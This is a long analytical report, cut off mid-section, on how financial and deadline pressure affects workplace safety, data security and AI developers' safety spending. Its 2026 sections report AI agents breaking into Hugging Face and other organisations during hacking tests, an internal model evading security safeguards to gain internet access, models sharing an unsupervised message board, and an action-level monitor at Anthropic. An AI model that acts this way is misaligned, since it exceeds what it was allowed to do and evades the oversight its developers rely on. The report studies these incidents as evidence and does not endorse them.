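Cohn and Wardlaw first looked at debt, because interest payments use up cash and existing loans make new ones harder to get. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year, and injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work were 6.5 percent higher. Current injuries were not related to later debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt. The evidence on cash reserves and cash flow was weaker, because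 their link with injuries disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself. They also cite a smaller study by Filer and Golbe, which found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt but did not compare each workplace with itself.

Firms choose how much to borrow, so Cohn and Wardlaw turned to three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a new US law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, and they brought back $312 billion. In 2007 credit markets froze, and firms whose loans happened to fall due struggled to renew them. Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers extra cash for other businesses they owned. For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw matched exposed workplaces with similar unexposed ones and estimated

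effect = (change in injury rate at exposed workplaces) − (change at matched workplaces)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything common to both groups, such as a general slowdown in production. For oil, whose price moved every year, the study used the same comparison with price as a continuous variable.

| Event | Exposed workplaces | Estimated change in injuries | Change scaled to one standard deviation of cash flow |
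|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Owner had foreign profits | 2.4% fewer | 8.7% fewer with more cash |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Owner had much debt due within a year | 2.8% more | 11.9% more with less cash |
| Oil prices, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 3.2% fewer when the price rose 2.7-fold | 8.4% fewer with more cash |

The larger figures in the last column are extrapolations, because Cohn and Wardlaw did not observe how much cash each firm gained or lost. For the tax holiday, they assumed that firms could spend three years of foreign profits at home. The evidence from each event also has a weakness. Workplaces exposed to the credit crisis were already on a different trend and differed from the comparison workplaces even after matching. The oil estimate depends on 150 exposed workplaces owned by 19 firms. When the researchers matched workplaces within the same industry,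 the tax-holiday effect lost statistical significance in one of their two models.

The events hit different firms, though, so a single hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern three times. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety also worsened after firms broke loan conditions and lenders gained more control. It attributes this to pressure to cut costs.

### Earnings targets and booms

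A firm with plenty of cash can still be under pressure. Stock analysts forecast its earnings, and a manager who expects to fall slightly short has a reason to cut costs or raise output before the year ends. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms that met or just beat these forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. In an article that Metroforensics (2017) reposted, they describe a sample of 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011.

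Injury rates were about 12 percent higher at firms that met or just beat the forecast, with estimates ranging from 5 to 15 percent. That means one employee in 24 was injured each year instead of one in 27, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. A bad year for business can't easily explain the difference, because the comparison group includes firms that missed their forecasts. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary expenses, which managers can reduce at short notice. The link was stronger where unions had less presence, according to WorkCompCentral's *Study* (2017).

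The main weakness is that firms were not randomly assigned to these groups. A surge in orders could push a firm just over its forecast and also exhaust its workers, even if managers cut nothing to reach the target. Cuts in discretionary expenses also do not prove that firms spent less on safety.

Madsen later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profit was close to the airline's goal, according to the BYU News article *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7 percent less likely for each 10 percent that profit deviated from the goal in either direction. This partly contradicts Rose, who found more accidents after less profitable years. In Rose's formula, accidents can only rise or fall steadily with the profit margin, so it could not have shown a peak in the middle.

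Strong demand for a company's product can also make work more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world metal prices to study US metal mines. A higher price gives a mine more cash to spend on safety, but it also makes each hour of lost production more expensive. Injury rates and violations of safety rules rose substantially when prices rose, while shocks that increased only the mines' cash lowered injury rates. Extra cash therefore improved safety, but the higher cost of lost production outweighed that benefit when prices rose. The result comes from a single industry, and some of the extra injuries may reflect new workers' inexperience, which Cohn and Wardlaw mention as a danger at fast-growing firms.

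### Drift towards the safety boundary

These studies record injuries and accidents, but they do not show managers deciding to accept more of them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an explanation that requires no such decision. It describes everyday work as moving around inside three boundaries: the point where the company fails financially, the point where the workload becomes unacceptable, and the point where an accident can happen. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do the job to keep the workload acceptable. Both tendencies move the work towards the accident boundary, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is.

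A shortcut that causes no accident becomes normal practice, and the next shortcut builds on it. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* adds that, in Rasmussen's account, nobody follows rules to the letter, so investigators can find a broken rule after almost any accident and blame human error. The voice assistant reached launch in a similar way, through a partial grant of engineers, a deferral and two signed acceptances.

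Several of the results fit Rasmussen's account. Injuries rose with financial pressure and with workload, and the effect of debt lasted for at least two years. Madsen also doubted that airline managers consciously cut safety to reach a target. But he found that airlines far below their profit goals had fewer accidents than airlines close to their goals. This fits Rasmussen's account less well, because the airlines far below their goals should be under the most pressure to avoid financial failure.

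These studies mostly don't test the central claim that unsafe practices build up by small steps. They compare yearly totals, which could be the same after one deliberate budget cut as after a hundred small shortcuts. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model also predicts more injuries under strong output targets. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to track how working practices change.

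### What random inspections achieved

Outside inspections can make work safer, but their effect is hard to measure because inspectors often choose the most dangerous workplaces. California's safety agency selected some workplaces for inspection at random, and *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, a later difference in injuries is much more likely to be due to the inspections.

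Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. If the safety improvements cost less than they saved, these firms would have been better off financially had they done more for safety before the inspections.

HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs* notes that the injury data came from the workers' compensation system. This is an advantage over using firms' own injury logs, because an inspector who checks a log may prompt the firm to record more injuries. The main limit is that the study covered single-plant firms, according to Harvard's 2012 summary, whereas a large company can move work, staff and money between sites. The study also tested a visit from a regulator with established standards,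 which is different from an inspection by the company's own safety staff.

### Security spending and data breaches

Studies of security are closer to the work AI companies do, though their data are weaker. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, describes research with Kwon on 2,386 US hospitals over five years. They separated proactive investments, which a hospital makes before a breach, from reactive ones, which it makes afterwards. Proactive investments went with fewer security failures and were more cost-effective. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* gives the period as 2005 to 2009 and the method as a Cox proportional hazard model, which has the form

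failure rate at time *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β*x*)

Here *h*₀ is the underlying failure rate, *x* describes a hospital's investments and other characteristics, and a negative β means that an investment is associated with fewer or later failures. The result supports early spending, but hospitals chose when to invest. Those that acted early may have had better managers, and those that acted late had already suffered a breach, which may indicate weaker systems. The comparison therefore can't show how many breaches a late investor would have avoided by acting sooner.

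Organizations can also buy security without fully using it. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) found that some hospitals adopt security practices more symbolically than substantively, which affects how much they benefit. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied hospitals that formally attested to meeting federal requirements for electronic records and found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. A hospital can therefore meet a spending or certification target and still be exposed to a danger the target does not address.

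*The impact of managerial myopia on cybersecurity*, by Zhang and three co-authors, tests earnings pressure directly, using US firms from 2005 to 2017. Firms that made unusually large cuts to discretionary spending were more likely to suffer data breaches, and most of the association came from firms that appeared to be cutting to reach a short-term earnings target. Firms also seemed to raise discretionary spending after a breach at a competitor. The breach findings match Caskey and Ozel's results on injuries, but discretionary spending covers much more than security, and a firm in trouble may have both weak systems and a shrinking budget.

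Earnings pressure may increase data collection too. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Chang, which found that companies at risk of missing their annual earnings tried to attract visits and sales by allowing more outside tracking of their website visitors. The same pressure could therefore expose more personal data while leaving less money to protect it.

Breach records are also less reliable than they look. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, found a spike in insider share sales in the ten days before firms said they had discovered a breach. They concluded that some firms probably knew earlier and misreported the date. Misreporting was more likely when the breach was severe, so the most important cases may have the least reliable records.

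### From workplace injuries to AI failures

The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year. Even injuries this frequent are counted only if someone records them. The US Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Occupational Injury and Illness Recordkeeping and Reporting* (2025) found that one contractor's injury records at a uranium facility were unreliable, and that some workers hesitated to report injuries for fear of retaliation. If firms under financial pressure hide more injuries, the studies above underestimate the effect of that pressure. Serious AI failures are rarer than workplace injuries, and developers report them less regularly.

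Suppose one of two equal-sized groups of companies has 12 percent more accidents, the difference Caskey and Ozel found for injuries. A researcher would need roughly 2,400 accidents in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent level. Rose studied about 1,000 accidents over 30 years and obtained a borderline result for an effect of 7.4 percent. Six frontier developers with ten serious failures a year each would take 40 years to produce 2,400. A study of AI companies could therefore fail to detect an effect of financial pressure as large as the one in factories. Counting near misses would supply more data, but Rose's data on international flights show how much reporting can distort such counts.

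The people harmed also differ. Employees can demand higher pay for dangerous work, and Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that an additional injury costs a firm about $99,000, although they advise treating the figure with caution. Customers whose recordings leak, or strangers harmed by a model's misuse, can't demand higher pay in return for the risk. AI companies may therefore bear less of the harm they cause, so injury studies may understate the danger for AI.

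Fast-growing AI developers, however, may find it easier to raise money than to find time or chips, so a shortage of cash may be the wrong kind of pressure to look for. The tax-holiday result, which associated extra cash with fewer injuries, has little bearing on a company in that position. The mining result is more relevant, since a metal boom and an AI boom both raise the cost of pausing production for safety. Caskey and Ozel's workload finding may also apply, with a launch date in place of an earnings forecast. Extra money would relieve the pressure only if it could buy more time or chips, and even Nvidia's researchers run short of chips.

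## What AI developers disclose about safety spending, and what they moved in 2026

Serious AI failures are too rare for the statistical methods that economists use on factories and airlines, so the companies' own disclosures are the most direct evidence of how much they put into safety. They disclose little. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the share of its compute used for safety in only one week. But in the second half of 2026, within months of a serious break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, both Anthropic and OpenAI moved staff or compute to safety work, or changed training dates for safety reasons. The size of these changes gives some indication of what the two companies had been doing before.

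### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Its September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reports this figure and also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

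Anthropic also reported that about 12 percent of the R&D compute that AI agents directed that same week went to safety projects, twice the overall share. One possible reason is that the largest training runs, which count as capability research, make up less of the agents' work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. The company also calls compute an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Safety can therefore account for a much larger share of a company's staff than of its compute.

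The 6 percent figure depends on how employees described their work, and Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for that one week. If employees had labelled 3 percent of R&D compute as capability research when it was really safety work, the true share would be 9 percent. An error of the same size in the other direction would make it 3 percent.

The post gives more detail about how one safeguard works than about what it costs. In August about 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, and a monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. These counts show how often the monitor intervenes, but not how many people or chips Anthropic assigns to it or how many harmful actions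 it misses.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. Without a definition, this is compatible with almost any figure, including 6 percent of R&D compute, since "efforts" can include staff time, policy work and public reports.

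### What the IPO filing shows

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement, the document a company must give US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Using the financial statements in it, Gan estimated that at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending served paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. By this estimate, most of the spending in both periods went to something else.

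That remainder includes capability research, model development, employees' own use of the models and service to free Claude users. It also includes some safety work, but the accounts don't show how much. The 73 percent therefore doesn't measure the share spent on safety, because it wouldn't change if Anthropic doubled or abolished its safety work by moving compute from or to other research.

| Figure | What it measures | As a share of | Period |
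|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Compute labelled as safety work | Anthropic's R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 |
| About 12% | Safety work directed by AI agents | R&D compute directed by AI agents | The same week |
| At least 62% | Spending on compute for anything except paying customers | Anthropic's compute spending | 2025 |
| At least 73% | The same | The same | First half of 2026 |

Combining the July figure with the filing gives a rough estimate of safety's share of all compute. Safety research would have used about 4.4 percent of the total (0.06 × 0.73) if the July week was typical, spending is a fair guide to compute, and the whole 73 percent was R&D. If free users and internal use took up a third of the 73 percent, the share would be about 2.9 percent. Both results are below 5 percent, the starting value in Gan's model.

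Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filing, so 4.4 percent of that would be about $240 million. This figure excludes safety staff and may exclude the compute that runs filters on customers' requests.

Anthropic can't give a more exact answer in the filing because it doesn't divide its accounts that finely. In passages that Gan quotes, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that it plans and assesses that compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so the total cost of the chips doesn't show which experiments ran on them.

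Gan also uses the filing to ask who should give up compute if safety work needs more. Anthropic calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that the company sells less service than customers would buy, and so values extra research compute above the revenue that compute would earn. Gan therefore argues that compute for additional safety work should come from capability research instead of from customers who already can't get enough. The conclusion is uncertain because the 73 percent includes free users and internal use. If those uses took more than about 9 percentage points, the true research share would be below 64 percent, the level at which Gan's main scenario starts to favor taking compute from research. This would be true regardless of how much compute customers could use later.

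### Whether anyone audits a safety share

No frontier developer appears to publish an independently audited figure for the share of its resources that goes to safety. Gan concludes that the companies do not yet keep the accounts such an audit would need. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its computing power concerned future use. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic divide compute between R&D and customers but do not list safety separately.

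Developers also release many of their major models with system cards, which describe the tests they ran and what they found. A card may show that a company tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, but usually not what the tests cost or how much work the company declined to fund. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, grades developers on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The grades can show that one company has better policies than another, but not how many dollars, staff or chips each devotes to safety.

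Outside reviewers may see evidence that the public does not. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes an unusually open review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. Because METR was assessing the speed of research, even an unredacted report would not have been an audit of safety spending.

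An audit would have to start with better records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all the compute it uses in a database, recording each workload's processor hours, type, model, data, and the person responsible. Reviewers would then classify the entries and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that a company could cheat a basic version of this system, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. They want to measure capability research, which uses a large share of compute. For safety research, an error of 6 percentage points could be as large as the share Anthropic reported.

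### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken in during a hacking test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents.

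In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi describes a failure of supervision that began before the Hugging Face breach. For months, OpenAI had trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and it found out only after the breach. The models may have needed new abilities to get into Hugging Face, but someone at OpenAI could have looked for the message board earlier.

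OpenAI responded by giving up training time. It announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around its security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 28 September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. It heeded the researchers rather than overruling them, although ignoring them would have been unusually hard to defend after a summer of public incidents.

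MIT Technology Review reported in September, citing OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, that the company was shifting 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. The size of the shift depends on whether that percentage refers to all compute or only R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that R&D used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so 10 percent of R&D compute would be only about 5 percent of the total. Safety's resulting share also depends on its starting share. An extra 5 percentage points would double a share of 5 percent but raise a share of 20 percent by only a quarter.

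### The staff and schedule changes at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to safety work. The security team for the imagined voice assistant had asked for the same kind of staff and mostly didn't get them.

Amodei announced further changes on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI development needs to slow down enough for companies to build AI safely, and presents Anthropic's changes as first steps. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it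 isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). Those are mostly research and infrastructure teams, so these employees are probably not the product engineers from August. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Its announcement doesn't give the share of staff working on safety. One hundred people would be 2 percent of a company of 5,000, or 10 percent of a technical staff of 1,000.

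Some of the changes concerned AI security. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make it harder for hackers to steal their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also began replacing outside software with its own, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described that number as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. People outside the company can't tell how many of the issues were serious.

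Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Security, alignment and other safety teams can use the model once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, which gives them a head start. The policy doesn't reserve compute for these teams, so the company could still give them very few chips during that time.

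Press accounts differ on how much Anthropic stopped. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but also reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most capable ones. Mathur and ABC News describe only the delay to pre-training, which fits better with the continued releases.

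### The commercial cost

Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial in this industry because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, the delay could halve Anthropic's lead. Google released Gemini 4 Neon at about the same time, so customers had a new alternative while Anthropic's next model was delayed.

When research moves faster, each week of delay also loses more progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. At that pace, losing six weeks of research would set progress back about as much as losing twelve weeks would have a year earlier.

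Anthropic had delayed a model for safety before, but much more briefly. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He postponed the release for further tests. After almost a week, the team decided that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful because of market pressure.

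That decision came when safety staff raised a specific concern about a finished model. The 2026 delay came before training had begun, and Amodei said there had been no security incident or credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic therefore lost more time on weaker evidence of immediate danger. Acting earlier also gives the company more room to change how it trains a model, since a safety team brought in late can often only add filters and warnings.

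Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic, whose shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, since it also reflects other news, and the shares had been falling. The company's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, before settling at about $1.3 trillion. Still, the rise suggests that shareholders don't always treat a safety delay as a loss. They may have expected the delay to prevent a costly accident or make customers trust Anthropic more.

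Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its share offering, so it was not short of cash. But it lost time to the delay, and the transfers took experienced engineers away from its other projects.

### The argument that revenue pays for safety

Developers argue that products and safety work support each other. The most advanced models are expensive to build, and safety researchers need them to study how such models fail. Revenue from customers, and the investment it attracts, pays for both the models and the research. A company that sold nothing might spend a high share of its budget on safety but have too little money to train a frontier model.

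Amodei also says Anthropic hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. He says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. After a few do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, although he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

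Capability research and safety work also overlap. Anthropic is using Claude to help write more secure replacements for outside software, and AI tools find weaknesses that human reviewers might miss. Anthropic is also changing its pre-training data to improve alignment, and better data could also make the model more useful. This spending is as hard to divide between safety and capability as the cost of training a model to follow instructions.

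However, as revenue grows, a company can spend more on safety even while safety's share of its spending falls. Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure was $1.39 billion in spring 2025, according to filing figures that Gan cites, and it had quadrupled to $5.56 billion a year later. If safety work had used 8 percent of that compute in the 2025 quarter and 4 percent in the 2026 quarter, its cost would have risen from about $111 million to $222 million. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had doubled safety spending, even though a critic would be right that the safety share had halved. The real percentages for 2025 are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anything like this happened.

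The argument is also hard to test because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, measures it and chooses which results to publish. It can classify a project that serves both growth and safety as either one. An independent record of the safety share over several years would show whether revenue had increased it. A figure for one week, based on the company's own definition, can't show that, even if every employee labelled their work honestly.

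Some critics doubt that faster growth would be worth it even if developers spent a higher share of their budgets on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. He considers its current safety standards far too low, so he doesn't think having competitors copy them would justify a faster race towards much more powerful AI. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Budget figures can't settle this disagreement, because it depends partly on how dangerous that AI would be.

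### What the shifts suggest about earlier levels

The transfers show that Anthropic had engineers who could do safety and security work but had assigned them to other projects. OpenAI also had compute it could give to safety. The companies could have made at least some of these changes earlier. Whether they should have depends on what they knew and on what changed during 2026.

Safety spending could have been about right at the start of the year and too low by the autumn. METR's estimate suggests that models were improving faster, and the summer's break-ins showed that agents could attack real organisations during a test. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a higher probability of a successful attack or a larger potential loss can justify more spending. AI tools for finding weaknesses also changed how much protection each dollar could buy. A security engineer who finds fifty weaknesses a week is worth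 more than one who finds five, as long as there are still weaknesses to find.

Alternatively, the companies may have underfunded safety all along, and the breach made that harder to ignore. Zhang and co-authors found a similar reaction in older industries, where firms' discretionary spending rose after breaches at competitors. A company that raises spending after another company's accident may have learned something new about its own risks, or it may have already known about them and only then decided that fixing them was worth the cost.

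Publicity is a third possible reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that reactions to Amodei's September essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the share offering to complaining that slowing down would be nowhere near enough. The essay's timing fits the marketing explanation better than that of the six-week delay, which Anthropic announced 11 days after its shares began trading. The offering was complete by then, though Anthropic still had reasons to protect its reputation.

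Comparing 2026 before and after July can't separate these reasons, because the breach affected the whole industry at once and left no similar developer unaffected for comparison. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the November delay, but Alberto notes that Amodei's September essay used the Hugging Face hack as an example of companies losing control. Anthropic's 6 percent is a useful baseline because the measured week ended the day before OpenAI announced its role in the breach. Repeating the measurement with the same labels would show whether Anthropic's staff transfers had also raised the safety share of compute.

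Some of the weaknesses found had little to do with sudden advances in AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes missing bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, which is a form of data collection. Anthropic's February risk report had not considered these platforms. After discovering the problem, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. This access remained possible for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April.

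Better accounts of safety spending might not have revealed either problem, because even a well-funded team can have no budget for a platform that nobody has added to its list of dangers.

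## Surveys and interviews with security officers and safety staff

Few companies publish even as much about their safety spending as Anthropic does, which means much of the remaining evidence comes from the staff who request the funding. Security officers mostly report growing budgets, while employees who work on the safety and fairness of AI products mostly report too little time, staff and authority.

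### What security officers report

BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports on two surveys of chief information security officers. The consultancy ran them with GLG, a firm that connects clients with experts, and received 300 responses in May 2025 and 302 in March 2026. The surveys asked how each company's cybersecurity spending had changed or would change year over year. BCG charts annual increases of 7 to 12 percent across past, current and coming years, and notes that spending keeps outpacing projections.

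The officers also said where they expected to spend more in 2026. Cloud security came first, at 69 percent of respondents, followed by data security at 65 percent. Fewer expected to spend more on controlling who can access systems (46 percent) or on encryption and key management (27 percent), the kinds of work that the voice assistant's security team had requested. These percentages don't reflect the size of the increases, so an officer who expected to add 1 percent to a budget line counts as much as one who expected to double it.

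BCG then asked how AI adoption would affect total security spending over the next three to five years.

| Expected effect of AI adoption | Share of officers |
|---|---|
| Higher spending for one or two years, then normal growth | 49% |
| Money moves between categories, with little net change | 18% |
| Lastingly faster growth in spending | 15% |
| Automation slows the growth in spending | 9% |
| Too early to tell | 6% |
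| Much lower spending | 3% |

Almost two-thirds therefore expected AI to raise their costs at least for a while. They answered four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some might now expect the increase to last longer.

Much of this money protects ordinary IT. BCG also asked which capabilities companies were "actively applying to secure AI systems, AI agents, or non-human identities", but this result covers only 70 respondents. Of these, 41 percent used formal AI governance processes, 23 percent monitored and logged their AI agents, and 16 percent had tools to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. With so few respondents, the 23 percent figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. BCG links wider use of such controls to less damage from AI-related threats, but it compares just 18 respondents with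 many controls to 26 with few. BCG also sells security advice to companies, so it gains business when executives worry that threats are outgrowing their budgets.

### Who pays for AI security

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data*, describes a larger survey of 3,120 security and IT managers at companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue. Only 30 percent of the companies had a dedicated budget for AI security, while 53 percent relied on their traditional security budgets. S&P Global's 451 Research conducted the survey for Thales, which sells cybersecurity products and therefore has a commercial interest in companies deciding that their defences are out of date.

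A company without a separate budget for AI security may still spend a lot on it, but the team responsible has to compete for money with other security spending, such as firewalls and laptop protection, before it competes with any product. Executives may also be able to move money out of a separate budget during the year, so the 30 percent of companies that have one may not have money reserved for AI security. Lichtenberg also reports that only 34 percent of organisations knew where all their data was. The rest can't fully estimate the cost of protecting it, whichever budget pays.

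In December 2025, Sapio Research surveyed 750 IT decision-makers in 12 countries for Exabeam, which sells security software. All worked at organisations with more than 500 employees. According to CFOtech's *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (2026), 44 percent of respondents named AI as a reason for larger security budgets, more than named anything else, but 44 percent also said AI would be the first thing they cut if money ran short. Ninety-five percent planned to raise security spending in 2026, and 74 percent expected growth of at least 10 percent.

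Most of the AI in this survey is software that helps security teams detect and handle attacks, so a company that cuts it might not be cutting the protection of its own models. Exabeam's executives concluded that security teams need better ways to prove the value of AI tools, but Exabeam sells such tools and has an interest in that conclusion. Still, 32 percent of respondents called AI the hardest security investment to justify to the business, even though 63 percent said they already calculated a return on their investments. This fits the difficulty of pricing an avoided loss, and it suggests that calculating a return does not always persuade a board.

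### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Three interview studies from before 2025 describe what happens to requests inside companies. Rakova and three colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. They found many of the practitioners through other participants' recommendations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs.

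Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI workers at technology and consulting firms with roughly 6,000 or more employees. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning outside responsible AI and described how other employees saw the ethics teams. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed a broader group in 2022. They asked software engineers whether they had "ever had ethical concerns with a software system they were asked to contribute to", received 115 answers and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Only 35 of the 115 worked at firms with 1,000 or more employees, so this study provides less evidence about large companies than the other two.

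#### Launch deadlines

Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely met open hostility and found most product teams agreeable until a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former employee of a large technology company recalled that the usual answer was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Interviewees said that leaders set these dates to beat investors' expectations, a pressure similar to that from earnings forecasts in Caskey and Ozel's study.

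Product managers controlled the time and most of the resources. If a dataset turned out to be flawed, ethics staff without funds tried to persuade the product team to pay for collecting a new one or relabeling the old one from its own project budget. Teams also tended to ask for a review after training a model and shortly before releasing it. Reviews at the design stage went better because suggestions could still change the product.

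Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only when journalists or regulators forced them to, so some practitioners asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. Several companies created full-time teams only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

#### Missing metrics

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work. Those in product teams had to express that effect in clicks, new users or lost customers. Performance reviews often ignored the work, and volunteers did not know how to mention it in their own evaluations.

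Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that earned money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He saw no evidence that strong during his internship, so the company kept prioritizing engagement. It had in effect put the burden of proof on the people asking for caution, who lacked the data systems to meet it.

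Engineers who received a fairness toolkit asked whether they had to score 80 or 85 percent, and often nobody could tell them. One interviewee had heard early in his career that adding a single ethics measure to the chief executive's main targets would change everything. Holmström and Milgrom's theory of incentives supports that claim only if the measure is good. Ali and colleagues add that staff can spend months trying to measure something unmeasurable instead of taking known precautions.

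#### Personal influence and reorganisations

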